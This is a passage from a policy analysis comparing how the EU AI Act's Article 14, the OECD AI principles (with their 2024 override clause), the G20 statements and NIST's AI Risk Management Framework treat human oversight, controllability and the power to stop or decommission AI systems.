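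Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to recital 73 in the Act's explanatory preamble, they may belong to different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system. This is the only part of Article 14 that always requires a human in the loop, because people must decide before the deployer acts.

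The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so a second check would be particularly valuable. Human oversight is still required, because the first four paragraphs of Article 14 still apply. But a country could end up with a stricter rule for security guards at a concert hall than for its border police, assuming that privacy law lets the hall scan faces.

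### The deployer's share

The duty to have someone watch the system is in Article 26, not Article 14. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the support they need. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, lists other duties for deployers in the same article, such as making sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

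The water company had a working stop switch but no night shift. If its pressure software counted as high-risk, the software's provider could have complied fully with Article 14, but the water company would almost certainly have broken Article 26.

Article 26 requires overseers to have "authority", which is probably the most useful word in the article. Under the Act, an exam board could not present a powerless advisory group like Ofqual's as its overseers. A nurse who may stop a device only after calling a manager would not qualify either.

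The EU AI Act sets no limit on an overseer's workload. A clerk who reviews four hundred automated refusals a day may have excellent training and full authority to reject any of them, but still have only about a minute for each. The duty to provide "support" might help, if regulators interpret it to include enough time. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, wants the overseer to have "a real job" and expects oversight to cost a little at first and save a great deal later. Experiments on automation bias could test whether overseers with enough time do correct the machine.

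### Controllability under another name

Paragraphs 1 and 4(e) of Article 14 require controllability, although the article does not use the word. Together they cover ISO/IEC's two conditions. Paragraph 1 requires interfaces through which people can effectively oversee the system, which lets the controller see the system's state. Paragraph 4(e) covers instructions, because a stop button works only if the system responds to it. Both requirements apply to the system itself, and the provider must meet them before any overseer starts work.

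The preamble is even more explicit. Recital 27 summarises the expert group's first requirement, including that humans can appropriately control AI systems as well as oversee them. Recital 73 calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and for a system that responds to its human operator. This is a stronger demand than anything in China's 2019 principles. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. AESIA also reads the article as requiring control, and writes that for effective oversight people "must have control over the system".

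Unlike ISO/IEC's definition, Article 14 requires the controller to be a natural person. An automatic cut-off, which ISO/IEC would accept as a controller, is therefore not enough unless the provider also gives people a way to oversee the system.

Some parts of paragraph 4 concern the overseer rather than the system's controllability. A bank employee can disregard a credit score without any special function in the software, as long as the bank lets her. Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind. An engineer can only make these things easier for the overseer.

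The words "as appropriate and proportionate" probably allow providers to omit the stop button from some systems, and reasonably so. Someone who uses software to sort CVs can close the window, so a separate button would add nothing. But it is hard to imagine how the provider of a surgical robot or an insulin pump could show that having no means of stopping the machine was proportionate. The requirement is therefore strongest for machines that can injure someone within seconds.

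### What the law left out

Article 14 leaves out much of human agency. The expert group wanted users to understand AI, challenge it and make their own choices about it. Article 14 gives its five abilities to the overseers the deployer has chosen. It gives nothing directly to a patient with an insulin pump, unless she is also the overseer, or to a job applicant whose CV the software has sorted. Other articles of the Act give affected people some rights.

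The self-assessment list presented over-reliance as a threat to the autonomy of end users, who may gradually stop thinking for themselves, whereas Article 14(4)(b) presents it as a weakness of the overseer that could let an error through. The psychological tendency is the same, but the legislators were concerned about the quality of the check, not about what happens to the person doing it.

The Act addresses some of the group's other concerns elsewhere. The bans in Article 5 include harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Article 27 requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. No provision clearly addresses the questions about attachment and addiction,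 unless the harm is serious enough to fall under a ban.

Most of the group's human-in-command concept is also missing from Article 14. One part remains in Article 14(4)(d), which lets the overseer decide not to use the system "in any particular situation", nearly the group's own wording. But the group also had in mind someone who considers the system's effects on the economy and society and decides whether to use it at all. Article 14 assumes the deployer has already decided to use it.

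In the 2020 Ofqual affair, an overseer with all five abilities could have corrected one pupil's grade, or thousands of them. But the more important question was whether an algorithm should adjust grades according to a school's past results at all, and answering it is not part of an overseer's job under Article 14. The Act allows an exam board to ask that question, but little in it besides the rights assessment in Article 27 would make the board do so.

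There are good reasons for the omission. An inspector who can test a stop button would struggle to test whether a board of directors has thought hard enough about society. The legislators also decided the worst cases themselves by banning nine practices. And a company that doesn't want to use AI needs no legal right to refuse it. But people who can't refuse, such as pupils and employees, lose out, because only the "human in command" was supposed to consider the wider effects on them.

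The law also weakens the trade-off between oversight and testing. The expert group said that systems people could hardly oversee needed more testing and stricter governance. Article 14(3) requires more oversight for systems with more autonomy, which makes sense until a system becomes too fast or complicated for anyone to follow. Providers of such systems must still meet the Act's requirements on risk management and accuracy, but Article 14 doesn't make those requirements stricter as oversight gets harder.

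### When the rules will apply

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, the regulation was signed on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. It left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
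|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. China's ethics review measures have no penalties of their own, but they have been in place since spring 2026. Until the EU duties apply, a European company can still sell exam-scoring software without meeting Article 14.

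One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires results, such as effective oversight, but leaves much of the method to "harmonised standards". Companies don't have to follow these, but they have a strong incentive to. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard setting* explains, if a product complies with a harmonised standard that the EU has officially cited, authorities and courts will presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. In practice, the standard on oversight may therefore determine what a stop button has to do.

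The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the others are still in development.

AESIA and VDE both refer to a planned document on logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. Oversight moved to a separate Part 3 of the series, which the German standards institute, DIN, published as a draft on 7 August under the same main title (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The public could comment until 7 October, and DIN sells copies from €105.20.

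The draft covers several matters that Article 14 leaves open. One clause addresses the reaction timeframe and could supply the missing time limit. Others address overloaded overseers and testing for automation bias. The draft sets separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for the transition to a safe state. For remote biometric identification, it covers the independence of the two reviewers and technical means of blocking unreviewed matches.

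The draft also divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. Retrospective review may not always give people real control over the result. A bank that finds a wrongly refused loan the next morning can usually still grant it, but with an insulin pump, a later check can only show what went wrong. The draft also includes a clause for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and its effect will depend largely on how easily a provider can invoke it.

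Who writes these clauses has become a political issue. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission, which had requested the standards, for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission's own guidance has mostly concerned articles other than Article 14. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that in July 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and on the transparency duties in Article 50. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) by FPF, a think tank on privacy and technology, lists further guidelines to come on risk management, quality management and the general requirements for high-risk systems. The Act as adopted in 2024 also obliged the Commission to issue guidelines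 on Articles 8 to 15, which would include oversight. For now, providers can find official advice on Article 14 in AESIA's guide, which is not binding and which AESIA intends to revise as the standards develop.

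## Where do the OECD principles put human control?

Since 2024, the OECD's Recommendation on AI has included the EU expert group's phrase "human agency and oversight" in Principle 1.2, on human rights. The power to override a system or take it out of service is in Principle 1.4, on safety, and accountability is a separate principle, 1.5. The original version, which the OECD Council adopted on 22 May 2019, had no clause on overriding a system.

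### From "human determination" to "human agency and oversight"

The OECD titled principle 1.2 of its 2019 AI principles "human-centred values and fairness". Under this principle, "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life cycle, should respect human rights and democratic values. To do so, they should adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human determination".

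The Recommendation did not define human determination. In an online explanation of the principle, the OECD equated the term with a "human in the loop", the strictest of the EU group's three modes. The explanation also mentioned human intervention and oversight, so the OECD had already referred to oversight before 2024.

The 2024 revision changed several provisions that affect human control:

| Provision | 2019 | 2024 |
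|---|---|---|
| Heading of 1.2 | Human-centred values and fairness | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy |
| Example of a safeguard in 1.2 | "Human determination" | "Human agency and oversight" |
| Plain explanations for people affected by a system, in 1.3 | Expected, so that they can challenge the outcome | Expected "where feasible and useful" |
| Overriding, repairing or decommissioning a system, in 1.4 | No clause | New clause |
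| Traceability and risk management | In 1.4, on safety | In 1.5, on accountability |

The newer phrase in principle 1.2, "human agency and oversight", is broader but may be easier to satisfy. A bank that checks its loan software's error rate once a month could plausibly claim to oversee the software, but could hardly claim that a human determined the outcome of each application. The newer phrase does have a much clearer meaning, though, because the EU's guidelines and self-assessment list explain it at length.

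Some smaller edits also concern people's power over AI. The 2019 list of values included "autonomy", which the OECD's current text changes to "autonomy of individuals", so it can't be taken to mean the autonomy of machines. The definition of an AI system, by contrast, no longer specifies that humans set the system's objectives. In 2019 it referred to "human-defined objectives", but since 2023 the objectives may be "explicit or implicit".

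Principle 1.3, on transparency, also addresses human agency. Under it, people harmed by an AI system should get the information they need to challenge its output. Unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, this gives a rejected loan applicant a way to object to the decision, although she can't override it herself.

### The override clause

Principle 1.4(b) is the closest the OECD comes to requiring controllability. Under this principle, mechanisms should ensure that AI systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if they "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

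Overriding, repairing and decommissioning an AI system are three different powers. Suppose a system that controls the heating and vents in a commercial greenhouse starts to overheat the tomatoes. The grower overrides it by opening the vents herself. The supplier repairs it by correcting the fault and putting it back into service. If the fault keeps returning, the grower may decommission the system and go back to thermostats.

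Repair is an unusual power to include. Neither Article 14 nor China's 2021 norms mention it, although TC260 similarly suggests that developers be able to return to an earlier version of a model. The OECD doesn't mention an emergency stop. Decommissioning means retiring a system at the end of its life cycle, which may take weeks, so in an emergency the grower would have to rely on the power to override. The word "safely" has much the same purpose as the "safe state" in Article 14, since the greenhouse still needs ventilation after the software is gone.

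The 2019 text already recognised that an organisation might decide to retire a system at any point while it was in use, but it did not call for anyone to make sure that this would be possible. In 2024 the OECD made retirement something the system should allow.

The clause does not specify who or what overrides a system. In a background note published with the Recommendation, the OECD describes the change as letting systems be overridden, repaired or decommissioned "by human interaction", but that phrase is not in the clause. An automatic cut-off could therefore satisfy principle 1.4(b), just as it could make a system controllable under ISO/IEC's definition. The clause is also in the passive voice, so it is unclear whether a system's developer or its user has to provide the mechanisms. Principles 1.2 and 1.5, by contrast, assign their duties to "AI actors".

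It is also unclear who decides what counts as "undesired behaviour". If a video app keeps teenagers watching late into the night, their parents may object, but the company may want them to keep watching. Under the clause, the company could treat the app as working properly unless the harm to the teenagers was "undue".

The OECD's own explanation, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, doesn't help much with these questions. It quotes the override clause but then names traceability and risk management as the two ways to keep systems safe. The OECD has since moved both to principle 1.5, so the explanation appears to be left over from the 2019 version.

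### Accountability is a separate principle

In 2019, principle 1.5 was a single sentence that made AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles. It did not mention stopping or overriding a system, and the current version doesn't either. The claim that Western texts treat human control as part of accountability is therefore wrong for both versions of the OECD principles.

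The revision did lengthen the accountability principle, by moving two provisions there from the safety principle. One is traceability, which means keeping records of data, processes and decisions so that people can later analyse what a system did. The other is risk management throughout the life cycle. OECD (2024), a report to the organisation's Council on how governments were using the principles, explains that both provisions apply to all the principles, not just to safety. The Council added the override clause to the safety principle at the same time.

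Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, show how much such a move can affect a comparison. They had used the OECD's principles to sort 74 types of regulatory requirement found in AI rules around the world. After the revision, they moved the requirements on risk from safety to accountability. Accountability's share of the requirements they counted rose to 32%, with the largest increases in Canada and the United States. The increase came from this reclassification, not from changes in any country's rules, but a reader who compared only the headings might have concluded that North American regulators had begun to put much more emphasis on accountability.

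The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* describes accountability as an expectation that organisations will make sure their systems work properly and be able to show that they do, for example through documentation or audits. After a bad outcome, organisations should also act to get a better one next time. This is broader than assigning blame, but it mostly concerns an organisation's conduct over months and years, whereas an operator may have only seconds to override a system.

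A hypothetical example shows how the OECD divides human control among its principles. A city uses an AI system to decide which families a social worker should visit. Human oversight under principle 1.2 might let a social worker visit a family that the system had ranked low. Under principle 1.4, the city should be able to override or withdraw the system if it starts leaving out a whole district. Principle 1.5 requires records that help the city explain why nobody visited a particular child.

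The principles overlap because the OECD intends them to be read as a whole. AI actors are accountable for respecting all of them, so the city must also answer for lacking a way to override the system. Accountability therefore supports control, but the OECD does not treat it as a substitute.

### What the OECD was responding to

The OECD had different reasons for its changes to principles 1.2 and 1.4. In its report to the Council, it linked human agency and oversight to misuse. People might use an AI system for tasks it wasn't designed for, exploit it for cyber-attacks, or misuse it by mistake. The revised principle 1.2 therefore mentions "uses outside of intended purpose" as well as intentional and unintentional misuse.

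The OECD's 2024 override clause came from discussions about humans losing control of AI. The report cites the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023, where loss of control was a key topic, and the summits then planned in South Korea and France. Fear of losing control was also a reason for TC260's loss-of-control principle in 2025. The OECD put the clause under safety, but the principle itself doesn't mention loss of control.

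OECD (2024) announced the revision on 3 May 2024 and attributed it to recent developments, notably general-purpose and generative AI. It listed safeguards for overriding, repairing and decommissioning systems first among the key changes, ahead of misinformation and responsible business conduct.

By contrast, *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post about the revision, presents the principles as a response to "tangible" risks such as privacy violations, rather than to hypothetical scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with the report's explanation of the override clause, since the summit discussions covered what might happen with both current and future systems. The report is better evidence of the OECD's reasons because it went to the Council that adopted the revision, while the blog post carries a disclaimer that it gives only its authors' opinions.

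It is less clear how many governments were worried about losing control. The OECD also sent a questionnaire to the countries that had adhered to the Recommendation, but only seven answered the question about the top risks of generative AI. Most of them named disinformation and threats to cybersecurity.

### What the qualifiers leave open

The Recommendation is voluntary, and its qualifiers give AI actors further discretion. Principle 1.2 introduces human agency and oversight with "such as", which makes them an example of a safeguard, so an organisation could choose others instead if they suited the context. A music app that recommends songs may reasonably have no human overseer, but the OECD does not explain how risky a system must be to need one.

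Safeguards under principle 1.2 must also be "consistent with the state of the art". This can make the principle stricter, because a company shouldn't rely on an outdated interface if better ones are available. But it can also give a company an excuse for weak oversight if nobody yet knows how to let a person follow thousands of automated decisions a second.

The override clause, principle 1.4(b), contains neither this phrase nor the words "where technically feasible", which the OECD used in the next clause, on protecting the integrity of information. Read closely, it therefore doesn't excuse a developer simply because an override is difficult to build. In this respect it is stricter than Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to build in oversight measures only when technically feasible. However, the OECD clause isn't law, as Article 14 is, and it still includes the qualifiers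 "as appropriate" and "as needed".

"As appropriate" could matter a great deal for models that anyone can download. Once people have copied a model onto their own computers, its developer can't override or decommission every copy. The developer might argue that a recall mechanism isn't appropriate for such a model. A critic could reply that a developer who can't withdraw a dangerous model shouldn't release it for download. The clause is compatible with both positions.

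These gaps are partly deliberate. The principles have to suit the very different legal systems of 47 adherents, including the EU, and their non-binding wording leaves each adherent to write its own rules. But some governments told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning such general principles into practical measures. The OECD has since published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which explains how companies can apply the principles together with the OECD's standards for responsible business.

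### What China endorsed through the G20

The OECD report lists the principles' adherents as of December 2023, which were the 38 member countries and eight others, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. China is not on the list, but it belongs to the G20, which adopted AI principles in June 2019 using wording taken from the OECD.

Ministers from all G20 members met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June. The annex to their statement, G20 (2019), reproduces the OECD's five principles almost word for word, including "capacity for human determination". The G20 "supports" these principles but only "takes note of" the OECD's recommendations on national policy. The statement describes the whole annex as non-binding.

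Eight days later, on 17 June, China's expert committee published its own principles, which call for controllable AI. This state committee chose different wording at home just after the Chinese government had accepted the OECD's wording internationally. Chinese officials evidently saw no conflict between the two.

At the Osaka summit later that month, the G20's leaders committed to "a human-centered approach to AI" but only welcomed the principles, according to the declaration in "The World and Japan" Database (2019). The G20 Research Group, which compiles the commitments from each summit, counts the human-centred approach as one and puts the welcome for the principles in brackets.

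The G20 digital ministers went slightly further in 2020. Their declaration, reprinted in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, supports both sections of the text and commits each member to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities". Each government decides for itself what that commitment requires.

The endorsement is therefore weak evidence of what China will do. Under the same annex, AI actors should respect "human rights and democratic values", but few people would conclude that China and the OECD's members agree about democracy. Someone who dismisses that phrase as diplomacy can't consistently treat "human determination" as a firm Chinese commitment. The annex does show that China had no objection in principle to the OECD's language on human control.

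China's endorsement also doesn't extend to the override clause, because the G20 copied the 2019 text, which lacked it. G20 leaders reaffirmed their AI principles in November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025) reports, but that does not by itself add the OECD's later changes. China had already gone further on its own. Its 2021 norms gave people the power to terminate an AI system's operation, more than two years before the OECD asked for a way to override one.

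## Why is controllability missing from NIST's list?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems:

- valid and reliable: they do their intended job and keep doing it
- safe: they don't put people, property or the environment in danger
- secure and resilient: they withstand attacks and unexpected events
- accountable and transparent: somebody answers for them, and people can get information about them
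- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how they work and what their output means
- privacy-enhanced: they limit intrusion into people's lives and data
- fair, with harmful bias managed: people look for discrimination and reduce it

Neither controllability nor human oversight is on the list, although the framework covers both elsewhere, mostly in its recommendations to organisations. NIST did not explain the omission in the framework, but its earlier drafts and its table comparing the seven characteristics with other policy documents give some clues.

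### Control under other headings

Under "safe", NIST mentions the ability to "shut down, modify, or have human intervention into" a system that behaves in ways people did not intend or expect. This is close to ISO/IEC's definition of controllability, but NIST presents the ability as one of several practical approaches to safety, along with simulation, testing and real-time monitoring. The OECD likewise put its override clause under safety in 2024.

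NIST adds under "valid and reliable" that people may need to intervene when a system can't detect or correct its own errors. For example, if an airport's AI baggage sorter misreads a torn label and routes a suitcase to the wrong flight without detecting the mistake, somebody has to take the suitcase off the belt.

In NIST's seven characteristics, the words "control" and "agency" appear under "privacy-enhanced", where they refer to people's power over their own data, bodies and reputations. Elsewhere in the framework, "controls" usually means measures that reduce a risk, as it does in cybersecurity. In the August 2022 draft, NIST wrote that trustworthy AI systems should achieve "a high degree of control over risk". Control over a risk is different from control over a machine. Insurance may limit a firm's financial risk from a conveyor belt, for example, without giving anyone a way to stop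 the belt.

Most of what NIST recommends about human control is in the second half of the framework, known as the Core. The Core has 72 recommended outcomes, which NIST groups into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies, "map" the context in which it uses AI, "measure" its tests, and "manage" its response to risks. These outcomes bear most directly on control:

| Outcome | Subject of the category it belongs to | What the organisation should have |
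|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.7 | Risk management policies | Procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely |
| GOVERN 3.2 | Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility | Defined roles for people who work with AI systems or oversee them |
| MAP 2.2 | Categorisation of the system | Documentation of the system's knowledge limits and of how people can oversee its output |
| MAP 3.5 | Capabilities, goals, benefits and costs | Defined, assessed and documented processes for human oversight |
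| MEASURE 2.6 | Evaluation for trustworthy characteristics | Evidence that the system is safe and can fail safely |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Strategies to maximise benefits and minimise harm | Mechanisms, and people responsible, for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system |
| MANAGE 4.1 | Response, recovery and communication | Monitoring plans that include appeal, override and decommissioning |

MANAGE 2.4 is the strongest of these provisions. NIST doesn't define its three verbs, but the airport could presumably supersede its baggage software by going back to an older program, disengage it by having staff direct the suitcases themselves, or deactivate it altogether. The organisation must also assign responsibility for doing so, and the people responsible must understand their role. The water company without a night shift would therefore not meet MANAGE 2.4, even though its stop switch worked.

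MANAGE 2.4 applies only when a system's performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". The OECD's clause is broader and also covers systems that risk causing undue harm. For example, a landlord might use software to find the highest rent each tenant will tolerate. If the software does this well, it is working as intended, and MANAGE 2.4 does not call for switching it off, no matter how badly the tenants fare.

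Other parts of the framework partly fill this gap. After the "map" stage, an organisation should know enough to decide whether to build or use the system. Under MANAGE 2.1, it should also consider workable non-AI alternatives. This is close to the EU expert group's idea of a human in command, which Article 14 of the AI Act largely omits. An exam regulator that followed NIST's advice would have to consider whether to use a grading algorithm at all.

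GOVERN 1.7 also applies to "phasing out" systems (NIST, 2023), and its wording covers planned retirement more than emergencies. Under this provision, retiring a system should not create new risks. For instance, if the airport's staff have forgotten how to sort baggage by hand, the airport should retrain them before it removes the software.

NIST doesn't think every AI system needs human oversight. Appendix C, on how people and AI interact, describes arrangements that range from fully autonomous to fully manual. A system may decide by itself, pass a decision to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. NIST gives video compression as a case where human oversight may be unnecessary, which is sensible, since nobody could usefully approve each frame of a film. However, the appendix has no test for which systems need oversight.

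Even where an organisation needs overseers, the framework leaves most of the details up to it. In the Playbook, an online companion to the framework, NIST is slightly more specific and suggests documenting the requirements, roles and responsibilities for human oversight of systems in use. But an organisation that does this can still decide how many overseers it needs and what they may do.

### What a place on the list would change

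The omission affects testing. Each of the seven characteristics has its own outcome under "measure", from MEASURE 2.5 on validity and reliability to MEASURE 2.11 on fairness. An organisation that works through them will evaluate and document its system's privacy risks, for example, but no outcome calls for the same work on controllability.

MEASURE 2.6, on safety, comes closest to covering controllability. The organisation should show that the system can fail safely, especially outside the limits of its knowledge, and its safety metrics should reflect response times when the system fails. But failing safely is a different ability from obeying a person. A baggage system that halts the belts when a sensor breaks has failed safely. If it sends two hundred suitcases to the wrong aircraft without detecting a failure, a person has to stop it. An airport could have good evidence that its system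 fails safely without ever having tested a stop command while the belts were full.

A careful organisation would probably test the command anyway. Under MEASURE 1.2, it should regularly assess whether its existing controls are effective, and a stop mechanism is clearly a control as NIST uses the term, meaning a measure against risk. However, the organisation has to make this connection itself. If NIST added controllability as an eighth characteristic and treated it like the other seven, the framework would have an outcome such as "the system's response to human intervention is evaluated and documented".

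Even if NIST added controllability as an eighth characteristic, organisations would not be obliged to adopt it, because they choose which of NIST's outcomes to pursue. They also set their own risk tolerance, the amount of risk they are willing to bear. The addition would mainly help people who already want to follow the framework and use its headings to plan their work.

Organisations that want more detail can combine the framework with other lists. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a page comparing the framework with other texts, includes a taxonomy of trustworthiness from the University of California, Berkeley, dated December 2023. The taxonomy extends NIST's approach by connecting the properties of trustworthy AI with stages of the AI life cycle, so that teams can fit them into their workflows. This would be useful for a property such as controllability, because engineers have to build a stop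 function early and operators have to practise using it later. NIST lists the taxonomy without endorsing it.

### How human oversight dropped out of the tables

NIST spent more than a year developing its list. In October 2021 it published NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a draft paper that sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into three classes:

- Technical attributes, such as accuracy and robustness, are under the designers' direct control, and an automated process can measure them.
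- Socio-technical attributes, such as explainability and safety, depend on human judgement.
- Guiding principles, such as fairness and accountability, reflect a society's values and depend too much on context for consistent measurement.

The paper also matched these classes with terms from other policy documents. NIST placed the EU expert group's "human agency and oversight" among the guiding principles, so it had considered the European requirement, but it did not add an equivalent of its own.

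The first full draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (March 2022) kept the three classes. By August, NIST had merged them into a single list of seven characteristics.

| Version | NIST's own list | EU "human agency and oversight" in NIST's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy, October 2021 | Twelve qualities in three classes | Among the guiding principles |
| Second draft, August 2022 | Seven characteristics | Included, apparently next to transparency and accountability |
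| Final framework and crosswalk, January 2023 | Seven characteristics | No entry |

In the August comparison, NIST seems to have matched "human agency and oversight" with its characteristic "transparent and accountable". This gives some support to the view that Western drafters treat human control as part of accountability. The evidence is weak, though, because every term in a comparison table has to go somewhere, and NIST discussed human overseers separately in the same draft, under the heading "Human Factors".

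NIST published the last comparison, the *Crosswalk*, on 26 January 2023, the day it released the framework. The *Crosswalk*, which NIST labelled a draft for comment, is a table that matches the seven characteristics with terms from four policy documents. The column for the proposed EU AI Act includes accuracy, cybersecurity, transparency and non-discrimination, but not human oversight, even though Article 14 of the proposal already had that title.

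A change in NIST's sources may partly explain the omission. In August 2022, NIST headed its European column "EU AI Act (Proposed)" but filled it mostly with terms from the 2019 ethics guidelines, such as "technical robustness" and "data governance". By January 2023, it had replaced them with terms closer to those in the proposed law. "Human agency and oversight" comes from the guidelines, so NIST dropped it with the others. But this doesn't explain why NIST left out "human oversight", which is in the proposal.

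Two American ideas about human control are also missing from the crosswalk. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights has a principle on human alternatives and fallback, which says people should be able to reach a human instead of an automated system where appropriate. NIST included the Blueprint in its crosswalk but left this principle out. It also left out "regularly monitored", a principle from Executive Order 13960 that it had included in both earlier comparisons.

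The OECD's "capacity for human determination" is harder to trace. NIST matched the whole 2019 principle containing it with "fair, with harmful bias managed", so anyone relying on the crosswalk would look for human determination under fairness. This is a poor match because a system can treat everyone equally without letting anybody intervene.

These gaps suggest that human control didn't fit well in any row of NIST's crosswalk. The crosswalk starts from the seven characteristics, so it tends to omit ideas that fit none of them. A company that used it to compare the framework with the EU's proposal could easily have overlooked human oversight, one of the proposal's main requirements for high-risk systems.

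### Possible reasons for the omission

All the explanations below are inferences from NIST's texts.

The difficulty of measuring human oversight may be one reason for the omission, but it can't be the whole explanation. NIST's work centres on measurement and standards, and in 2021 it put the European term in the class that it considered impossible to measure consistently. That class also included accountability, fairness and transparency, yet NIST put all three on its final list.

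That reason is even weaker for leaving out controllability in the engineering sense, because an engineer can send a stop command a thousand times, count how often the system stops, and time its response. Under NIST's 2021 definition, controllability in this sense would have been a technical attribute, like accuracy. NIST may not have considered it, because the policy documents in its comparisons named human oversight or monitoring, not controllability.

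The engineering definition of controllability was available by then. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary that also defines controllability. It used ISO/IEC TS 5723, another vocabulary from 2022, to define accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety. NIST was therefore willing to borrow from international standards, but it left controllability off its list.

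Another possible reason is that people carry out oversight, while the list describes qualities of systems. This would explain why NIST put oversight among its recommended outcomes. However, the list includes accountability, which is a duty of people and organisations. A reviewer at Avanade, a technology consultancy, raised a similar objection to the first draft, arguing that privacy is "an outcome, not a characteristic", because people expect a system to respect their privacy, not to be private itself. NIST kept privacy on the list as "privacy-enhanced". It evidently didn't apply a strict definition of a characteristic, and controllability would have met one better than several of the terms it chose.

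NIST also wanted a framework that suited every sector and did not prescribe particular methods. A general demand for human oversight would suit some uses poorly, such as video compression. But this may not fully explain the omission, because NIST accepts that all seven characteristics rarely apply in every setting. It lists privacy, for example, even though privacy matters little for software that sorts gravel.

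Doubts about human overseers are a more convincing explanation. In the August 2022 draft, NIST warned that organisations often have unclear expectations of the human "in the loop". Responsibility tends to fall on subject experts, such as doctors or loan officers, who may be unable to oversee a system they didn't help develop. Having an overseer would then be poor evidence that the system deserves trust. In the final version, NIST moved much of this discussion from the chapter on trustworthiness to Appendix C, where it calls for more research on whether people have the power and incentive to challenge AI output.

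These doubts are a good reason not to treat human oversight as a sign of a trustworthy system, but they don't apply to controllability, because whether a stop command works doesn't depend on the competence of the person in charge. The simplest explanation for the omission is probably that NIST saw the power to stop a system as a means to safety and included it under safety. On this view, the United States gave less prominence to an idea similar to China's controllable AI, but did not reject the Chinese idea.

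### American texts that put it more plainly

The idea was familiar in Washington before NIST began its list. In February 2020, the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for its own use of AI, one of which is that AI should be "governable". The department committed to designing AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to being able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

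"Governable" is the closest American counterpart to *kekong*. Both words describe a quality of the system without specifying who governs or controls it. The American principle is more specific than principle V of China's 2019 text, because it includes the power to switch a system off. It is also much narrower, because the Defense Department wrote it for itself, while the Chinese committee addressed everyone involved in developing AI. The department had an obvious reason to be specific, since a weapon that selects the wrong target can kill people within seconds.

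Executive Order 13960 followed in December 2020 and set nine principles for federal agencies' use of AI outside defence and national security. Under the "regularly monitored" principle, agencies should test their AI applications and maintain mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate those that perform inconsistently with their intended use. NIST used the same three verbs and nearly the same condition in MANAGE 2.4, so it almost certainly took the provision from the order.

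This history helps explain why the power to deactivate AI is so inconspicuous in the framework. The order put this power under monitoring, which people do while a system is running. In 2021, NIST placed "regularly monitored" among the guiding principles rather than the technical attributes. It then turned the order's duty into a recommended outcome, but made neither "monitored" nor "governable" a characteristic. An agency covered by the order had to consider deactivation, whereas a private company that follows NIST's framework can choose whether to do so.

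### The revision, and the change to "super intelligence"

NIST is now revising the framework. According to a notice in NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as upcoming work in March 2026. The notice mentions no plan to add control or oversight to the seven characteristics.

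The instruction could still affect human oversight. GOVERN 3.2, on the roles of overseers, belongs to a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, which NIST will presumably have to rewrite or remove. GOVERN 3.2 itself doesn't mention diversity, so NIST could easily move it to GOVERN 2, which covers responsibilities and training and would suit it better. If NIST deleted the whole category, the framework would lose its clearest recommendation to define who oversees an AI system. MAP 3.5 would still call for documented oversight processes, but those processes are supposed to follow the policies an organisation sets under "govern".

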